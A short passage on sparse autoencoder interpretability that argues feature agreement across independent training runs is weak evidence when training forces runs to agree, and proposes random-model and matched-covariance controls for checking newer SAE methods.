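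The odds that a matched feature is genuine depend on q, the chance that a misleading feature recurs in a new run. If training forces the runs to agree, q is 1, and a match does not change the odds.

L1 penalties, HierarchicalTopK, weight penalties, ordering and ConSDL don't have this flaw, because each run trains without reference to the others. Their runs could still agree partly because the training rule favors the same axes every time, for reasons unrelated to the model. An auditor can test this by applying the same method to a randomly initialized copy of the model, or to random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. L1 ReLU SAEs passed the second test in Li's work on vision models. An auditor would need to run the same control on the newer methods before treating their higher agreement as better evidence.
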